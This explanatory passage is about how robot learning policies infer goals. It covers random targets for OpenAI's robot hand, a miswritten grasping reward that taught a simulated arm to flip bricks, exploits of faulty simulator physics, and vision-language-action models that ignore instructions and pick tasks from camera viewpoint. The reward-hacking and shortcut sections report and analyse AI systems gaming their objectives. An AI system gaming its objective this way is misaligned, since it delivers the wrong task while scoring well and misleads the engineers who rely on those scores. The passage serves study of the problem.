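The game agents had to infer their goal from rewards, but OpenAI's robot hand received its goal, a target orientation for the block, as an input. A policy can still ignore an input if doing so doesn't reduce its reward in training. A program chose the hand's targets at random, so a policy that ignored them would have missed nearly all of the reward. Randomizing only friction and colors would not have made the reward depend on using the target input.

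### A new target each time

Andrychowicz and colleagues began each simulated episode with the block in a random orientation on the palm. The target orientations were also random, except that one face of the block had to point straight up, as Akkaya and colleagues describe for the later version.

Consider a policy that ignores the target g. It turns the block from orientation q₀ to orientation q_T in the same way whatever the target is. The rewards for turning add up to the reduction in the angle d, and their average over random targets is

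$$\mathbb E_g\big[d(q_0,g)-d(q_T,g)\big]=0$$

This holds if the block starts and ends with a face pointing up, because all such orientations are equally far from a random target on average. The policy therefore earns nothing for turning the block, and it gets the 5-point bonus only by luck. If all faces and directions are equally likely, a block lying still matches about one target in 47, because the right face is on top one time in six, and the block then points within 0.4 radians of the right direction about one time in eight.

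If the target had always been the red face up, a policy that turned the red face up without using the target input would have earned full reward. Randomizing textures and friction, however widely, would not have changed that, because this policy and one that followed the target input would have behaved identically in every world. By the criterion from the game experiments, none of those worlds would have distinguished the two goals.

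Experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI support half of this argument. The policy that trained without random physics or noise still had random targets, and it learned to reach them in simulation, so following the target did not depend on random physics. They did not test a fixed target with random physics, so only the calculation supports the other half.

The real hand clearly used its target. Akkaya and colleagues report that the three best policies trained with ADR took about five seconds per target. A hand that ignored the target and put the block down in random upright positions would need about 47 tries on average.

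In 2018 the researchers accidentally left the block's orientation out of the policy's inputs. The policy received only the rotation still needed to reach the goal. That rotation can be the same whichever color is on top, so the policy had no direct way to favor one face. The omission made little difference to performance.

### A separate program for the puzzle

The Kociemba solver, an existing program, computed the moves that OpenAI's robot hand used to solve the Rubik's Cube, and the policy controlling the hand received them one at a time as subgoals. A subgoal for turning a face specified an angle for each of the six faces, and a subgoal for a flip also specified an orientation for the whole cube.

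The program generated training subgoals randomly instead of taking them from solutions. If the simulated cube was aligned, the subgoal was a quarter turn of the top face half the time, in a random direction. In all other cases, it was a flip to a random orientation, with any misaligned faces straightened. The reward did not depend on whether the cube was solved. In the real trials, the policy scrambled a solved cube, and if it finished, the researchers had it carry out the same moves in reverse. The policy could switch from scrambling to solving without retraining because both were lists of subgoals.

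The way the hand recovered from mistakes gives some evidence that it tracked these subgoals. It sometimes turned the wrong face by accident, and the best policies usually turned that face back and then completed the original subgoal. When the whole cube slipped instead of one face turning, the policy rearranged its grip and tried again, usually successfully.

A policy would learn to do this because the reward depended on the distance to the complete target, so turning the wrong face lost reward and turning it back recovered the loss. A policy that had learned only a fixed set of finger movements for "turn the top face" would not be expected to undo the mistake. Akkaya and colleagues observed these recoveries but did not count them, so the success rate is unknown.

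### A wrong reward in every world

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agents learned a proxy for it. A robot can also learn exactly what its reward specifies and still do the wrong thing, if engineers wrote the reward incorrectly. Better training then only makes the robot better at the wrong task.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Jaco arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacked bricks alone, because its random movements almost never stacked them, so they added rewards for intermediate stages. In the final version, the arm earned up to 0.125 per step for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table, up to 0.5 for carrying it toward the second brick, and 1 for stacking it.

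In an earlier version, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. If the program measures height at a point on the underside, for example, turning the brick over raises that point without lifting the brick. Under the 3 cm rule, a brick at that height counts as gripped, which is reliable only if the program measures the right point.

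Let r be the reward the engineers intended and e the error in what they wrote. A policy trained in random worlds then maximizes

$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi)+\mathbb E_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\mu)}\Big[\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

J is the average return under the intended reward, as before. The world's settings μ affect what the arm can do, but they do not appear in the error e. The error is therefore the same in every world, and averaging over more worlds does not remove it. Popov and colleagues already started episodes with the arm in random positions, and it still learned to flip the brick.

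A policy can also exploit faulty simulated physics. In that case the reward is correct, but the movement is impossible in reality. OpenAI's simulator, for example, let the pieces of the cube sink slightly into one another under force, which hard plastic does not do. A policy could learn to rely on this effect. If the effect is strong in some randomized simulations and weak in others, relying on it no longer increases the average reward.

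The table compares three ways for a robot arm to earn a lifting reward. The numbers are invented, and the contact error occurs in 30% of the randomized simulations.

| Behavior | Score in one faulty world | Average over random worlds | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the brick | 0.9 | 0.9 | Lifts the brick |
| Relies on the contact error | 1 | 0.3 | Fails |
| Flips the brick, with the wrong reference point | 1 | 1 | Flips the brick |

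With randomization, lifting scores higher than relying on the contact error, but flipping still scores highest. A real arm can flip a real brick, so the robot would still make this mistake after transfer. Randomizing the reference point would help, since only lifting raises every point on the brick, but an engineer who thought of that could correct the reward instead.

There is little evidence that randomization removes exploits. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that it makes policies "less likely to overfit to a specific simulated environment", but this is a general rationale, not a test on a known exploit. Randomization also cannot help if the simulated physics is wrong in the same way at every setting, though the policy will then probably fail on the real robot, and engineers will notice.

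A wrong reward is harder to notice from the scores than a wrongly learned goal. An agent that runs past a moved coin loses reward, so the problem shows up in its score, but an arm that flips bricks still scores well in new conditions, so somebody has to watch what it does.

Another of Popov and colleagues' agents held the brick but never stacked it, because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Under the final reward values, holding the brick for all 150 steps of an episode would earn at most 75 points, while keeping it stacked for 100 steps would earn 100. If the earlier values were similar, the reward as written favored stacking, and the agent had instead learned a behavior that was easier to find.

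Varying the starting positions eventually let the researchers use a much simpler reward. They started episodes at random points along the successful runs of an arm that could already do the task, and every agent learned to stack using only the reward for stacked bricks. This made the error-prone intermediate rewards unnecessary, though it did not correct a wrong reward. The method requires a trained controller or a person who can demonstrate the task.

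### Doing the task without the instruction

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which receive the goal in words. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so nobody has to write a reward. They can still learn to ignore the stated goal if the image alone is enough to infer it.

Let v be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action. Information theory gives a limit on how much the words can matter:

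$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the correct action once the image is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If each training scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, and a policy can do just as well in training without using the instruction. The random targets kept this uncertainty high for OpenAI's hand.

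*When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes two groups of tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. LIBERO-Object varies the objects but keeps the layout fixed. LIBERO-Goal keeps both fixed and varies only the task, so the image alone cannot show what the robot should do.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered versions of these tasks. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, less than moving the camera or changing the robot's starting position did. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best models, fell from 97% to 82% when the instructions were rewritten. Some rewrites replaced an object's name with a description, so simple keyword matching could not easily explain this tolerance. The models might have either understood language well or not been using it.

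When OpenVLA-OFT was given a blank instruction, its success on LIBERO-Object barely changed, though it dropped significantly on longer tasks. When the instruction was changed to name a different target in the same scene, for example the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The models tended to go for the original object, which suggests that they were ignoring the instruction and not just failing to pick up the new object.

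The wording of an instruction is a nuisance variable, because rewording it without changing the task should not change the robot's behavior. Naming a new target should change the behavior. A model that ignores words altogether will tolerate rewording but fail to respond to a new target, so tolerance of rewording is not evidence that a robot follows instructions.

Fei and colleagues also found that several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target itself moved. They conclude that these models had learned where the target usually was instead of what it was. This is the same kind of shortcut as carrying every mug to the left of the sink.

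*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table gives the success rates of π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets, with and without a proposed addition called Residual Affordance Steering.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 29% | 43% | 2% | 30% |
| π0 with the addition | 79% | 96% | 5% | 69% |

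The command contains no information about the task, so when the model succeeds, it must be inferring the task from the scene. The addition raised success to 96% on LIBERO-Object, but almost every attempt at LIBERO-Goal still failed because the same scene fits several tasks. High scores in this test therefore show that a model can guess the task, not that it would obey a different instruction. A household robot needs to follow instructions because a kitchen nearly always allows more than one task.

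### Two cameras and two tasks

Training on a larger dataset does not always solve the problem. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) combines over a million recorded robot episodes from many smaller datasets, each with its own surroundings, cameras and tasks. For *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three policies trained on OXE to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one of the smaller datasets and the can task from another, so the policies had probably learned to choose a task from the scene's appearance.

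Xing and colleagues measured how strongly an irrelevant feature v, such as the camera's viewpoint, is linked to a relevant one u, such as the instruction. They assume that the two are independent within each smaller dataset. If two equally large datasets share no viewpoints and no instructions, the link across the combined data is

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

C is the total variety (entropy) of viewpoints and instructions within each dataset, added across the datasets and measured in bits. With one viewpoint and one instruction per dataset, C is 0 and the link is at its maximum of 1. With four viewpoints and four instructions per dataset, all equally common, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. An image's dataset can still be identified from its viewpoint, which rules out half of the instructions. Only overlap between the datasets prevents this, and the link disappears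 when both contain the same viewpoints and instructions in the same proportions.

An experiment in LIBERO confirmed this pattern. One training dataset paired a range of viewpoints with a set of object positions, another paired a different range with a different set, and the test swapped the pairs. Policies that had relied entirely on viewpoint began to succeed when each dataset became more varied or the two datasets became more alike.

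More variety also did harm in one experiment, where the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own. A policy called MiniVLA never succeeded in the swapped tests, because the viewpoint identified the exact task. Random camera positions help only if the program draws them independently of the task, as domain randomization normally does.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks with a real robot arm, filming each task from a different camera position. When they requested one task but filmed from the other's position, the robot often did the other task. They tried two remedies. The results below are people's scores of how strongly the robot relied on the camera viewpoint as a shortcut, where lower is better.

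| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped views |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one view each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third task filmed from both views | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images of each task from the other view | 0.15 | 55% |

The third task worked even though it never showed either original task from the other viewpoint. It gave each viewpoint a second instruction, so the policy could no longer infer the instruction from the viewpoint alone and had to use the words. In another real-robot experiment, digitally swapping objects between images lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. These were small experiments, and Xing and colleagues have not shown that artificial images would work on a dataset as large as OXE.

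Other researchers change the training method. *LangForce* (2026) describes an ordinary model as overconfident when it guesses the key nouns of an instruction from LIBERO-Goal images, even though those images fit several instructions. Its training method keeps the model more uncertain, to make it rely on the words, and the paper reports better performance on LIBERO-Goal tasks. Varied data alone may not be enough. He and Xu point out that training a model to produce robot movements can erode the language and image understanding it started with.

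Fei and colleagues continued training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its overall success rate on their altered tasks rose from 68% to about 80%. With new camera positions, the rate rose from 56% to 93%, but with rewritten instructions it rose only from 81% to 86%. A rewritten instruction still asks for the original task, so even this gain does not show that the model had begun to follow the words.
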